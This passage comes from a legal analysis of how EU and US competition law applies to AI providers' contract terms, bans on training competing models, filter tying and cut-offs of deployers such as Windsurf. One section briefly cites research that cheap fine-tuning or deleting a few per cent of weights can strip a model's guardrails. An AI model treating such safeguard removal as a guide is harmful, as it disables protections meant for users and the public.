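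An acceptable-use policy could conflict with the rule on customers. A provider that told a French deployer not to sell to German firms would clearly risk breaking it. A ban on serving arms makers or casinos is harder to classify. The provider would argue that the ban restricts a use of the model rather than a group of customers, and that a deployer selling its own software does not resell the provider's service.

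The Commission's guidelines also allow even a hardcore restriction to fall outside Article 101 if it is objectively necessary. Their example is a restriction that enforces a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers for health or safety reasons. A provider that forbids malware or child sexual abuse material is likewise helping to enforce the criminal law. But political campaigning and licensed gambling are legal, so OpenAI could not rely on that example for its own bans on them. It would have to argue that these bans do not appreciably restrict competition, or that they meet the conditions of Article 101(3).

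Some deployers' contracts fall outside the exemption because it generally excludes agreements between competitors. There is an exception for a supplier that also sells downstream, so the exemption can cover Anthropic's contract with a maker of coding tools even though Anthropic sells its own, Claude Code. But if the toolmaker also offers its own general-purpose model, the two firms compete in supplying models too, and the exception no longer applies.

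### Choosing customers by objective criteria

Makers of perfume and watches often supply only approved shops, a practice EU law calls selective distribution. The Court of Justice set out a test for such systems in *Metro* (1977), after the German electronics maker SABA refused to supply a cash-and-carry wholesaler. The product must need such a system, and the supplier must choose dealers by objective, qualitative criteria that are the same for everyone, are applied without discrimination and go no further than necessary. A system that meets these conditions does not restrict competition under Article 101, whatever the supplier's market share.

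In *Coty* (2017) the Court accepted that protecting a luxury image can justify a selective distribution system, and that a perfume maker may bar its approved dealers from selling through visible third-party platforms such as Amazon. Keeping a hacking model out of criminals' hands ought to be a good enough reason too. Still, the Court has been sceptical of safety claims that go beyond what the law requires. In *Pierre Fabre* (2011), which concerned a cosmetics maker that required a pharmacist to be present at every sale, it recalled that it had rejected similar arguments about preventing incorrect use in cases on non-prescription medicines and contact lenses.

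Selective distribution limits who may sell and forbids those sellers to supply unapproved resellers. An ordinary acceptable-use policy does not fit this model well, because it lets almost anyone sign up and then regulates what they do. OpenAI's approval rule for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models is much closer. Its Daybreak programme also selects customers, but they use the models themselves rather than resell them. A court might still apply the *Metro* conditions to Daybreak by analogy, because they are a sensible way to tell whether a provider is screening for risk or protecting its own sales.

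Of those conditions, OpenAI would find uniform application the hardest to show. It may make exceptions to its usage policy for "specific partners", and an applicant to Daybreak can hardly predict how OpenAI will judge its ability to strengthen the cybersecurity "ecosystem". Published standards for identity checks and security, with reasons for each refusal, would be easier to defend. A system that fails the *Metro* test can still be lawful. The block exemption covers selective distribution below the 30 per cent ceiling even without objective criteria, and above that ceiling an authority still has to show harm.

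### Exclusivity and a foreclosure example

Exclusive contracts with customers are the classic way for a supplier to shut out rivals. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not require a deployer to buy from one provider alone, but a negotiated contract might, or might offer a discount so large that the deployer moves all its work to that provider. EU rules treat an obligation to buy more than 80 per cent of one's needs from a single supplier like full exclusivity. In August 2025 X and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that an exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone had shut out rival chatbots. That autumn the judge refused to dismiss the case but did not rule on its merits.

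Suppose a provider has 35 per cent of the supply of models to deployers, and 80 per cent of its deployers agree to buy from nobody else. If all its deployers spend the same amount, rivals can no longer compete for

0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28

or 28 per cent of demand. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington observed that an exclusive contract usually has to close off roughly 40 or 50 per cent of a market to break section 1. At 28 per cent the provider looks fairly safe. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

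| Provider's share of supply | Part of its sales under exclusive contracts | Demand closed to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 35% | 80% | 28% |
| 55% | 80% | 44% |
| 85% (three providers together) | 80% | 68% |

A count of deployers can overstate or understate the closed share. If the 80 per cent of deployers who are bound were mostly small firms that accounted for half of the provider's sales, the closed share would be 17.5 per cent. The 55 per cent in the third row is Anthropic's share of spending on direct model access in Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey. A provider with that share and the same contracts would fall within the *Microsoft* range. At the 40 per cent that Menlo reported for 2025, the contracts would close off only 32 per cent of demand.

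The percentage is only a screen, partly because it leaves out time. If the contracts last a year and expire evenly, about 2.3 per cent of total demand becomes available to rivals each month. If deployers can leave on 30 days' notice, a rival with a better or cheaper model can win nearly all of the contracted demand within weeks. American courts have often treated short, easily ended contracts as harmless. Long contracts are much more serious in a market where the best model changes every few months.

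The percentage also doesn't show how much business a rival needs. A newcomer that must win a tenth of the whole market to pay for training its models needs 14 per cent of what remains open in the original example, which it might manage. If the three largest providers all used such contracts, as in the last row, it would need 31 per cent. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from what accumulates through training, fine-tuning and feedback from use. A rival shut out of the most demanding coding customers would lose the feedback from their use as well as the revenue.

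The *Microsoft* court said that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can break section 2 even when they close off less than 40 or 50 per cent of the market. The EU has no fixed figure. It considers the combined effect of similar contracts across a market, and it is much stricter with exclusivity imposed by a dominant firm.

### Compulsory safety filters

A provider might require its deployers to use its own safety filter, even if they would rather buy one from a specialist. Competition lawyers call this tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), a Louisiana hospital required surgical patients to use one firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court held that surgery and anaesthesia were separate products, because patients or their surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist. But 70 per cent of the parish's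 patients went to other hospitals, so the hospital did not have enough market power for the tie to be illegal per se.

The same two questions would decide most disputes over filters. Cloud platforms and specialist firms sell filters that work with many models, which suggests separate demand. A filter that runs inside the provider's own service is harder to separate. The *Microsoft* court declined to apply the per se rule to software integrated into a platform because integration often improves a product, so a deployer would probably have to prove harm under the rule of reason. In Europe, providing the filter for free would not be a complete defense. In 2007, the EU's General Court upheld a finding that Microsoft had abused its dominance by bundling its media player with Windows at no extra charge.

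OpenAI's service terms contain a mild version of such a tie. They protect customers against copyright claims only if the customers use OpenAI's own safety features. A customer may add another company's filter but loses the protection if it replaces OpenAI's, so a specialist can sell only what its filter does beyond OpenAI's. OpenAI has a straightforward reason for the condition, which is to limit the claims it has to cover, much as an insurer does by requiring a smoke alarm. The condition would be more suspect if it covered filters that had no bearing on copyright, or if OpenAI refused to accept an outside filter that worked equally well.

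### Product plans, user data and vague bans

Before approving a risky use, a provider may reasonably ask what the deployer is building, and it may need to read flagged traffic to catch misuse. If the provider also sells a competing product, its product team can use the same information to learn what to copy and when the deployer will launch.

When a supplier and buyer compete downstream, the EU exemption covers information they exchange only if it relates directly to carrying out the contract and is necessary to improve production or distribution. Under the Commission's guidelines, future resale prices and, in most cases, information about identified end users are unlikely to qualify. Misuse reports that stay with a safety team would have a good chance of qualifying, but product plans passed to sales staff would not. Amazon's 2022 settlement with the Commission is a useful precedent, because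 Amazon promised not to use independent sellers' private data in its own retail business. American law has no equivalent rule for supply contracts, so a deployer there would have to show that the disclosure harmed competition, perhaps because firms had held back new products for fear of copying.

Vague bans create a different risk, because a provider that ignores most breaches has a ready-made ground for removing any deployer it dislikes. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their providers' terms ruled out such uses. A provider can usually rewrite the ban too. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the online terms of 86 AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not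 the user, change them at any time. They sampled widely available tools, so large deployers may have negotiated better terms.

A provider may also have a financial interest in how it enforces its rules. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal-technology company that uses OpenAI's models, and Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) conclude in *AI Neutrality* that this gives OpenAI an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups. This is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. They add that no current law prevents such favouritism. That is roughly right for the US, because the federal statute on price discrimination applies to goods rather than services, and section 2 requires monopoly power or a dangerous probability of it. The claim is too strong for the EU, where a dominant provider may not put some deployers at a disadvantage by applying different conditions to equivalent transactions.

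### Bans on building competing models

Bans on competing products and models deserve the most attention because they restrict competition with the provider. Henderson and Lemley collected the wording of these bans from eight developers' terms, mostly in versions from 2023 to early 2025.

| Developer and product | What a customer may not do with the service or its outputs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop competing models |
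| Google, Gemini | Develop competing models |
| Anthropic | Develop any competing product or service, including models |
| Midjourney | Develop or offer competing products or services |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Create, train or improve any other AI service |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Create or improve any other foundational generative model |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Improve any other large language model |
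| Cohere, Aya Expanse | Generate synthetic data for commercial purposes, including training |

The clauses of Microsoft, Stability AI and Meta apply even where there is no competition. A hospital that used Copilot's answers to improve its own appointment-booking system would breach Microsoft's clause. Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name. That suggests a large developer can operate without the ban, although Meta was giving its models away and had less to lose from copying than a company that sells access.

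Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban, so a competitor cannot avoid it by taking out a personal subscription. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, refer to exceptions that Anthropic has "expressly approved", but the sentence is ambiguous and may allow exceptions only for resale.

OpenAI's 2025 *Services Agreement* bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* let customers use outputs to build classifying models, provided they kept those models to themselves, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. A deployer could therefore use outputs to improve a model on OpenAI's servers, but not to build a competing one that it could take elsewhere, which made it harder to leave. Those terms also protected both sides from claims for lost profits, except where the customer had broken the restrictions. A customer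 that deliberately trained a rival model also risked losing the general cap on its liability, because the cap did not cover wilful misconduct.

**The safety case.** A model trained on another model's answers can lack the original's safeguards, because whoever trains it can leave out the refusals. Copying can be quite easy. In 2023 Stanford researchers used Meta's open Llama weights and answers from an OpenAI model to build Alpaca, a much smaller model with similar output. The original provider cannot monitor such a copy or cut off its users.

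But safeguards can disappear without distillation. Research cited by Henderson and Lemley showed that less than a dollar's worth of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could produce a version of ChatGPT with no guardrails, and that deleting 3 per cent of a model's weights could have the same effect. Those results date from 2024 or earlier, and providers may have closed some of the gaps since. Still, they weaken the argument that a ban on distillation is what keeps capable models safe. That argument would be much more convincing from a provider that allowed distillation by customers who kept equivalent safeguards.

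The investment case is the free-riding argument from *Sylvania*. Suppose a provider spends $100 million teaching a model to analyse contracts, and a rival can pick up most of that skill from 2 million answers at five cents each, a total of $100,000. The next provider may then decide not to make a similar investment. A US court would count the incentive to invest as a competitive benefit.

Henderson and Lemley object that the providers trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission, and defend this as fair use, while using contracts to deny competitors the same freedom. This complaint about fairness is hard to answer, but it does not settle the economic question, because the incentive to invest may need protection however the provider got its training data. That depends on how much of the return a copier can take, and how soon. If McCabe is right that accumulated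 learning matters more than single outputs, a rival that has only those outputs will stay some way behind, and the provider can earn a good deal in the meantime. Neither side has published the figures a court would want, such as how far distillation has reduced a provider's sales or research spending.

**The case that the bans suppress rivals.** Deployers are well placed to enter the model business because they already have customers and know where existing models fail. A coding-tool company might begin with Claude, learn which answers programmers accept, and train a cheaper model of its own on them. Anthropic's ban prevents this. The ban also covers more activity as more programmers use AI for everything they write, even though its wording hasn't changed. Read literally, a ban on using the service "to build a competing product" covers a rival's engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug.

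Most of the clauses are narrower than Henderson and Lemley suggest when they describe them as an attempt to prevent any competition at all by a company that uses a model's outputs. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer may not use the service to build a rival, but it may still use Claude for its accounting and build the rival with other tools. A potential competitor's flat promise not to compete looks much more like an agreement to divide a market than this kind of restriction does.

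The foreclosure calculation is little help in measuring the harm from a ban on building rivals, because the ban closes off no demand: every deployer can still buy from anyone. A US plaintiff would have to show that the ban kept out firms that would otherwise have become serious competitors, and that those firms had no good substitute for the forbidden outputs. Most of the developers in Klyman's 2024 survey had some ban of this kind, which reduces the alternatives. But some open models carry no such ban, and the best open models are only about three months behind the frontier. Many entrants could therefore train on the outputs of a slightly weaker model instead, which is a real handicap for a firm building a frontier model but a minor one for a firm building a model to process invoices.

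In the EU, the ban may count as an obligation not to make competing products, because the exemption's definition includes indirect obligations. Since providers' terms have no end date, the ban would then lose the exemption unless the deployer could end or renegotiate it with reasonable notice and at reasonable cost. Most deployers can stop using a model whenever they like. But if a provider claims that the ban still applies to old outputs after the contract ends, it may be restricting competition after termination, which the exemption allows only in narrow circumstances. Losing the exemption would not make the ban illegal, because an authority would still have to prove its effects.

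### Whether the bans are enforceable

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms, although some had suspended accounts. They doubt that such a claim would succeed. Developers probably own no copyright in a model's outputs, and perhaps none in its weights. A developer that sued for infringement would also face the defence of copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court applied this defence to a software licence that barred the customer from developing competing software for 99 years.

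A developer would therefore sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected X's attempt to enforce its terms of service against a company that copied public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge held that enforcing the terms would give X a private copyright system with no room for fair use. An appeals court in New York had reached a similar result in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying lyrics that Genius did not own. Courts that follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) are more willing to enforce such contracts, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

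Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable because they can protect interests other than control over copying. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, protects those people's privacy and reputation. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the terms with the clearest safety purpose are easier to enforce than the ones that protect providers from competition. They would still prefer that legislatures, not providers, decide which uses of AI are harmful.

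A ban that no court would enforce can still restrain a deployer. The provider can suspend the deployer without going to court, and a start-up's investors may not want to test whether the ban is enforceable. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research showing that unenforceable terms still deter people, and propose penalties for companies that rely on them too heavily. A deployer may therefore need an antitrust claim as well as a defence to the contract claim.

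The closest American test of such a claim is a case against LinkedIn rather than a model provider. Subscribers to LinkedIn's premium service sued the company in 2022, alleging that it had protected a monopoly in professional networking. According to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Dismisses Class Action Suit Against Social Networking Company* (2023), the judge dismissed their first complaint, which relied partly on LinkedIn's exclusive data-sharing agreements. The subscribers then alleged that LinkedIn gave developers access to private user data through its programming interfaces only if they promised not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let that claim go ahead.

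The ruling gives deployers some support, though weak, for arguing that a monopolist that is free to refuse access may still break the law by granting it on condition that the customer does not compete. At that stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, and the main evidence for the promise was a 2019 blog post. The district court remarked that the agreements LinkedIn had produced so far did not contain the outright promise the subscribers described. It left open whether the agreements were vertical or horizontal, and it did not require proof of foreclosure because the subscribers had said they were not bringing an exclusive-dealing claim.

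The parties later agreed a settlement under which LinkedIn would give up such conditions for three years. The subscribers' lawyers would receive up to $4 million and the roughly 9 million subscribers would receive no damages, according to Legal Newsline. In December 2025 the judge rejected the settlement, citing "several obvious deficiencies", as Bloomberg Law reported in *LinkedIn, Plaintiffs Denied Settlement in Monopolization Lawsuit* (2025). The judge reasoned that nobody had shown three years would be long enough for a competitor to emerge, and that LinkedIn could comply by giving its data to no one. A deployer that persuaded a court to strike out a ban on competing models would face the same danger, because the provider might end the deployer's access altogether.

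## Refusing, rationing or cutting off access

A provider that loses an argument over its contract terms can usually stop supplying the deployer instead. US law nearly always allows this, and so does EU law if the provider is not dominant. Under EU law, a dominant provider needs a good reason, and a 2025 judgment about an app for charging electric cars means that more refusals now require one.

### The American freedom to refuse

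In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a soap maker for refusing to supply dealers who undercut its suggested prices. The Supreme Court held that a seller acting alone may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, as long as it does not aim to create or maintain a monopoly.

That proviso has rarely helped a plaintiff. Deployers would cite *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint pass with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. It ended the pass after Highlands rejected a smaller share of the revenue, and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up ticket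 sales and skiers' goodwill to weaken a rival, and had no convincing business reason to do so.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said *Aspen* was "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 liability. A federal statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals, and a customer of one rival alleged that Verizon had deliberately handled the rivals' orders badly. Because Verizon had never shared the network voluntarily, the Court did not treat its reluctance as evidence that it wanted to monopolise. The Court also feared that forced sharing would discourage investment and make judges regulate prices.

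*FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) narrowed the exception further in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Qualcomm licensed its patents to phone makers but refused to license rival chipmakers, some of which it had dealt with before. The federal appeals court found no duty to deal, because Qualcomm had changed its practice to earn more from phone makers and treated all rival chipmakers alike. By then, even the FTC no longer defended the trial judge's finding of a duty.

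A deployer that loses access would therefore have to show that the provider has monopoly power, or is dangerously close to it, and that the provider ended a voluntary and profitable relationship while still selling the same service to similar customers. The deployer would also have to show that the provider's only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now for larger profits once the deployer was gone.

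This last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a maker of coding tools pays Anthropic $10 million a year, of which $6 million is profit. If Anthropic cuts it off and all the tool's users go to OpenAI, Anthropic loses $6 million and a court may wonder why it did so. But if enough users move to Claude Code to bring in $7 million of profit, Anthropic is better off immediately. If computing power is scarce and another customer will pay the same for it, Anthropic loses nothing. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a software developer's claim failed largely for this reason. Microsoft had shown Novell's predecessor a useful feature of Windows 95 and then withdrawn it, but Novell could not show that Microsoft had given up any profit by doing so.

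A deployer has a better claim if the provider makes supply conditional on the deployer not dealing with a rival. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that an Ohio newspaper with a local monopoly broke the law by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. A monopolist provider that threatened to cut off deployers unless they stopped offering GPT models would risk similar liability. Where the provider sets no such condition, Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) is right that current US antitrust law offers deployers little help.

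### The stricter European rule

The traditional EU test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner, who published the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, wanted a much larger newspaper group to carry it in its home-delivery scheme. The Court of Justice held that a dominant firm must open such a facility to a competitor only if the facility is indispensable to the competitor's business, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the refusal has no objective justification. The scheme was not indispensable because Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, even though these were less convenient. He also could not show that it was indispensable just because a second delivery scheme would be uneconomic for a newspaper as small as his.

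Few deployers could pass that test while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell capable models. But existing customers have somewhat more protection. In *United Brands* (1978), the seller of Chiquita bananas stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had joined an advertising campaign for Dole, a rival brand. The Court accepted that a dominant firm may take reasonable steps to protect its commercial interests, but held that cutting off a long-standing customer went too far.

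*Alphabet v AGCM* (2025), known as *Android Auto*, limits *Bronner*. Android Auto is Google's system for using phone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google replied that the only apps it admitted from other companies were media and messaging apps, for which it had built templates. It later cited security and the need to ration the staff time that a new template would take. Google's own navigation apps, Maps and Waze, were already on the system.

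*A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, an academic commentary, recounts that Google offered Enel two alternatives, supplying its charging data to Google Maps or building a separate app for each carmaker. Enel declined both, and in April 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

JuicePass had done well without Android Auto, and Enel managed over 60 per cent of Italy's charging stations. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, therefore asked whether access could be indispensable if it merely made an app more convenient. According to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), the Court of Justice instead asked whether access had to be indispensable at all.

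In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that refusing to connect an app to a platform built for others to use can be abusive if the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can survive without it. *Bronner* protects a firm that built something solely for its own business, because a duty to share would interfere with its property and freedom of contract and might discourage it from investing. Those concerns carry much less weight when the firm built a platform for others to use. A competition authority must still show that the refusal could hinder competition. Growth by Enel and its competitors did not rule that out, since they might have grown faster with access.

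Google could justify its refusal if no template existed for this kind of app and providing one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. The absence of a template alone was not enough. If neither ground applied, Google had to build one within a reasonable time, allowing for Enel's needs and the technical difficulties. It could charge a fee that reflected the actual cost and gave it an appropriate benefit. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that failing to answer a request for access may itself suggest that a refusal is unjustified.

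The dominant firm must put forward its justification first, and the authority must then rebut it. Google failed at this stage too. Bird & Bird's *Italy* reports that the Council of State substantially upheld the Italian decision in October 2025. The judges found Google's reasons unconvincing, partly because an internal document suggested that it had excluded JuicePass as a matter of policy rather than for security. Google had also allowed an app from Kakao, a Korean company, which undermined its argument that the system was closed.

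### What Android Auto means for models

Programmers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic and OpenAI offer APIs so that other firms can build on their models, which is close to the Court's description of Android Auto. A dominant provider might reply that its API was never open to competitors because its terms excluded them. That argument would be weak if the provider had knowingly supplied competing coding tools for years. It would be much stronger for a model that the provider had used only in its own research and never sold, and *Bronner* would probably still govern a demand for access to such a model.

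*A Landmark Judgment* warns that the new rule could largely displace the old one, since almost every digital platform depends on outside firms. It also objects that earlier exceptions to *Bronner* concerned firms that had already given the claimant access on bad terms, whereas Google had never admitted JuicePass. This objection is serious because providers spend billions on models before they know whether they will earn the money back. But a provider that has decided to sell access to thousands of firms loses less by adding another firm than a newspaper loses by delivering its rival's paper, particularly if the provider can charge its usual price.

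The duty to build a technical route could matter for safety restrictions. Suppose a dominant provider refuses to supply a drug-discovery company because the provider's filters cannot distinguish legitimate research from an attempt to make a toxin. Even if the refusal is justified at first, the company could argue that the provider must develop a monitored version for verified laboratories, for which it may charge. However, the Court referred to the security and integrity of the platform, and a toxin harms people with no connection to the platform. A court would have to extend the exception to cover misuse. It would be odd if a model provider could not refuse access to protect the public when Google can do so to protect a car's screen.

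British courts may take *Android Auto* into account but do not have to follow it, because it was decided after Brexit. *Bronner* became part of UK law before then, so a deployer might have to prove that access is indispensable in the UK but not in the EU.

### Who has lost access, and why

The best-documented cut-offs are Anthropic's, and most of them had little to do with dangerous uses. In April 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, had annual revenue of about $100 million and was discussing a $3 billion sale to OpenAI. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic notified Windsurf that most of its direct access to Claude would end within five days. Ramzanali and Rajan collected the explanations that followed. A spokesperson said Anthropic was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and two days after the notice its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan,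 said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf said it had wanted to pay for all the capacity it needed.

Anthropic may well have been short of computing power, but it is Kaplan's remark that explains why Windsurf was the customer to lose capacity. The sale to OpenAI fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by November 2025 the tool offered Anthropic's models again.

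If Anthropic had been dominant in Europe, *United Brands* would have made it harder to defend cutting Windsurf's access. Both disputes began when a customer grew close to a rival, and Anthropic might instead have kept supplying Windsurf until the sale closed, on condition that OpenAI's staff could not use the service. But Anthropic's dominance is doubtful, since Menlo put its 2025 share at 40 per cent. In the US, a claim would have faced the same problem and would also have had to meet the *Qualcomm* test.

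In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models in coding, writing and safety before it released GPT-5. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude this way. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice and helped to improve safety. It added that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Without that exception, Anthropic would have been protecting its position at some cost to safety.

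In January 2026, Anthropic blocked a deployer's customer. Engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were using Claude through Cursor, an independent coding tool, and Anthropic cut off their access but not Cursor's. According to Brookings, xAI was using the tool to help train and test its own models. According to an internal xAI message obtained by reporters, the block came from a new Anthropic policy for major competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper. That is too strong for a restriction on one well-funded competitor that could buy other models, but the block shows how little control Cursor has over whom it can serve.

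Security played a larger part in the exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own regional ban to companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms based in such countries, wherever those companies operated. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could distil its models and compete with American companies. The first reason concerns national security, and the second is partly commercial. A German software firm with a Chinese majority owner and no interest in building models could argue that an audit would be enough. Still, Anthropic gave up revenue from customers who mostly did not compete with it, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely.

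Anthropic limited outside tools in 2026 mainly because of capacity. Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and some had been using their subscriptions through tools such as OpenCode, a competitor to Claude Code. In January Anthropic blocked tools that posed as Claude Code, saying they produced unusual traffic and made faults hard to diagnose. In April it stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools. It said it had not designed subscriptions for such heavy use. Customers could keep using these tools if they paid for the extra usage.

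The explanation is plausible, because a flat fee cannot cover unlimited use, but the change also helped Claude Code. Suppose a programmer with a $200 monthly subscription uses tokens that would cost $1,000 at API prices. If the subscription covers only Claude Code, the same use through a competing tool costs five times as much, even if the tool itself is free. In European law, such a gap between wholesale and retail prices is a margin squeeze, and since *TeliaSonera* (2011) it can be an abuse even where the input is not indispensable. In the US, *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) almost rules out such a claim against a firm with no duty to deal. A token limit that applied equally to Claude Code and outside tools would deal with the cost without favouring either.

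Google did much the same in February 2026, when it suspended subscribers who had connected its Antigravity coding service to OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, who was Windsurf's chief executive when Anthropic cut it off and had since moved to Google, said this use had degraded the service for others. OpenAI, by contrast, let subscribers use its Codex plans in some outside tools. Neither Google nor OpenAI is publicly known to have cut off a competitor as clearly as Anthropic cut off Windsurf.

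OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy in November 2025 was much more clearly about safety. FoloToy made a talking teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, and consumer researchers found that the bear would discuss sexual subjects and explain how to light matches. OpenAI, which does not make competing toys, suspended the company for breaking its rules.

Rationing is harder to detect than a cut-off, because the customer keeps its account but gets slower service or a smaller quota. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission found that one cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for its best chips to serve a partner, a large model developer. A deployer in that position would want to know who received the capacity. A real shortage should lead to limits on heavy users whether or not they compete with the provider, and the limits should ease when more chips arrive.

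### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

The closest enforcement on access terms for AI concerns Meta, but there AI developers are the ones that need access. Businesses use an API to message customers on WhatsApp, and several chatbot makers had used it to offer their assistants there. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI. A travel agent could still use a chatbot to help customers with bookings, but OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT from WhatsApp.

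| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta's ban takes effect for newcomers |
| 4 December 2025 | European Commission opens its investigation, leaving out Italy |
| December 2025 | Italian authority orders Meta to suspend the ban in Italy |
| 15 January 2026 | Ban takes effect for assistants already on WhatsApp |
| 9 February 2026 | Commission sends Meta formal objections |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
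| 15 April 2026 | Commission objects to the fee |
| 9 June 2026 | Commission orders free access across the European Economic Area |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |
| 20 October 2026 | Commission publishes its full decision |

Italy's authority acted first. It named Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia (a smaller Spanish-made assistant) among those affected and sought to protect the country's 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. The Italian case ended in June 2026 without a final ruling on the ban. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported that the authority lost its power to apply Article 102 there once the Commission extended its own case to Italy.

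The Commission's provisional order rests on findings that Meta was, "at first sight", dominant in consumer messaging apps and had abused that position, and that waiting for a final decision risked serious and irreparable harm. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) described the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". This applies the reasoning of *Android Auto* to a platform that had already given rivals access. The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms in force before the ban.

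In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the new fee restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said rivals could not afford the fee, so access "remains, in practice, blocked". A dominant model provider could expect similar treatment if it replaced a cut-off with a price no deployer could pay.

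Meta's best point is that the order sets a price of zero, while other businesses pay for parts of the service. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reported that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". *Android Auto* itself allows a dominant firm to charge for access. The Commission could answer that it was only restoring Meta's earlier terms while it investigated, and Ribera stressed that Meta did not have to build anything new. But the order can last until June 2029, a long time to fix a price based on a provisional view of the law.

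Slaughter and May, which represents Meta, confirms that Meta appealed in August. According to a legal commentary summarised by PYMNTS, the final case will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. If the General Court follows *Android Auto*, the case probably will not depend on this, and Meta will have to argue that it never built the business API for chatbots or that excluding rival assistants did little harm.

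The Commission relied on Article 102 because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's special law for the largest platforms, did not cover the WhatsApp case. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that the Act requires messaging services to connect with rival messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants to a business API. The Commission was able to use the Act for Google's Android, where it set binding terms for rival assistants a month after the WhatsApp order, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

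The WhatsApp case may be most useful to deployers for its speed. Enel got a final judgment seven years after its request, whereas the chatbot makers got an order less than five months after the ban reached existing users. Even that would have been too slow for Windsurf, which had five days' notice. The Commission has imposed interim measures only twice under its current powers, in this case and against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, though Ribera said it would use them again in similar circumstances. A case against Anthropic or OpenAI would also need persuasive evidence of dominance, which the Commission already had against Meta.

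### A duty to treat deployers alike

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan proposed a US statute that would apply without proof of dominance. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. They adapted the wording from the 1934 statute on telephone companies. A provider could still charge more for faster service, but it could not give companies it had invested in first access to scarce computing power, or charge a customer for using several models. It would also have to publish its policies on refusing service.

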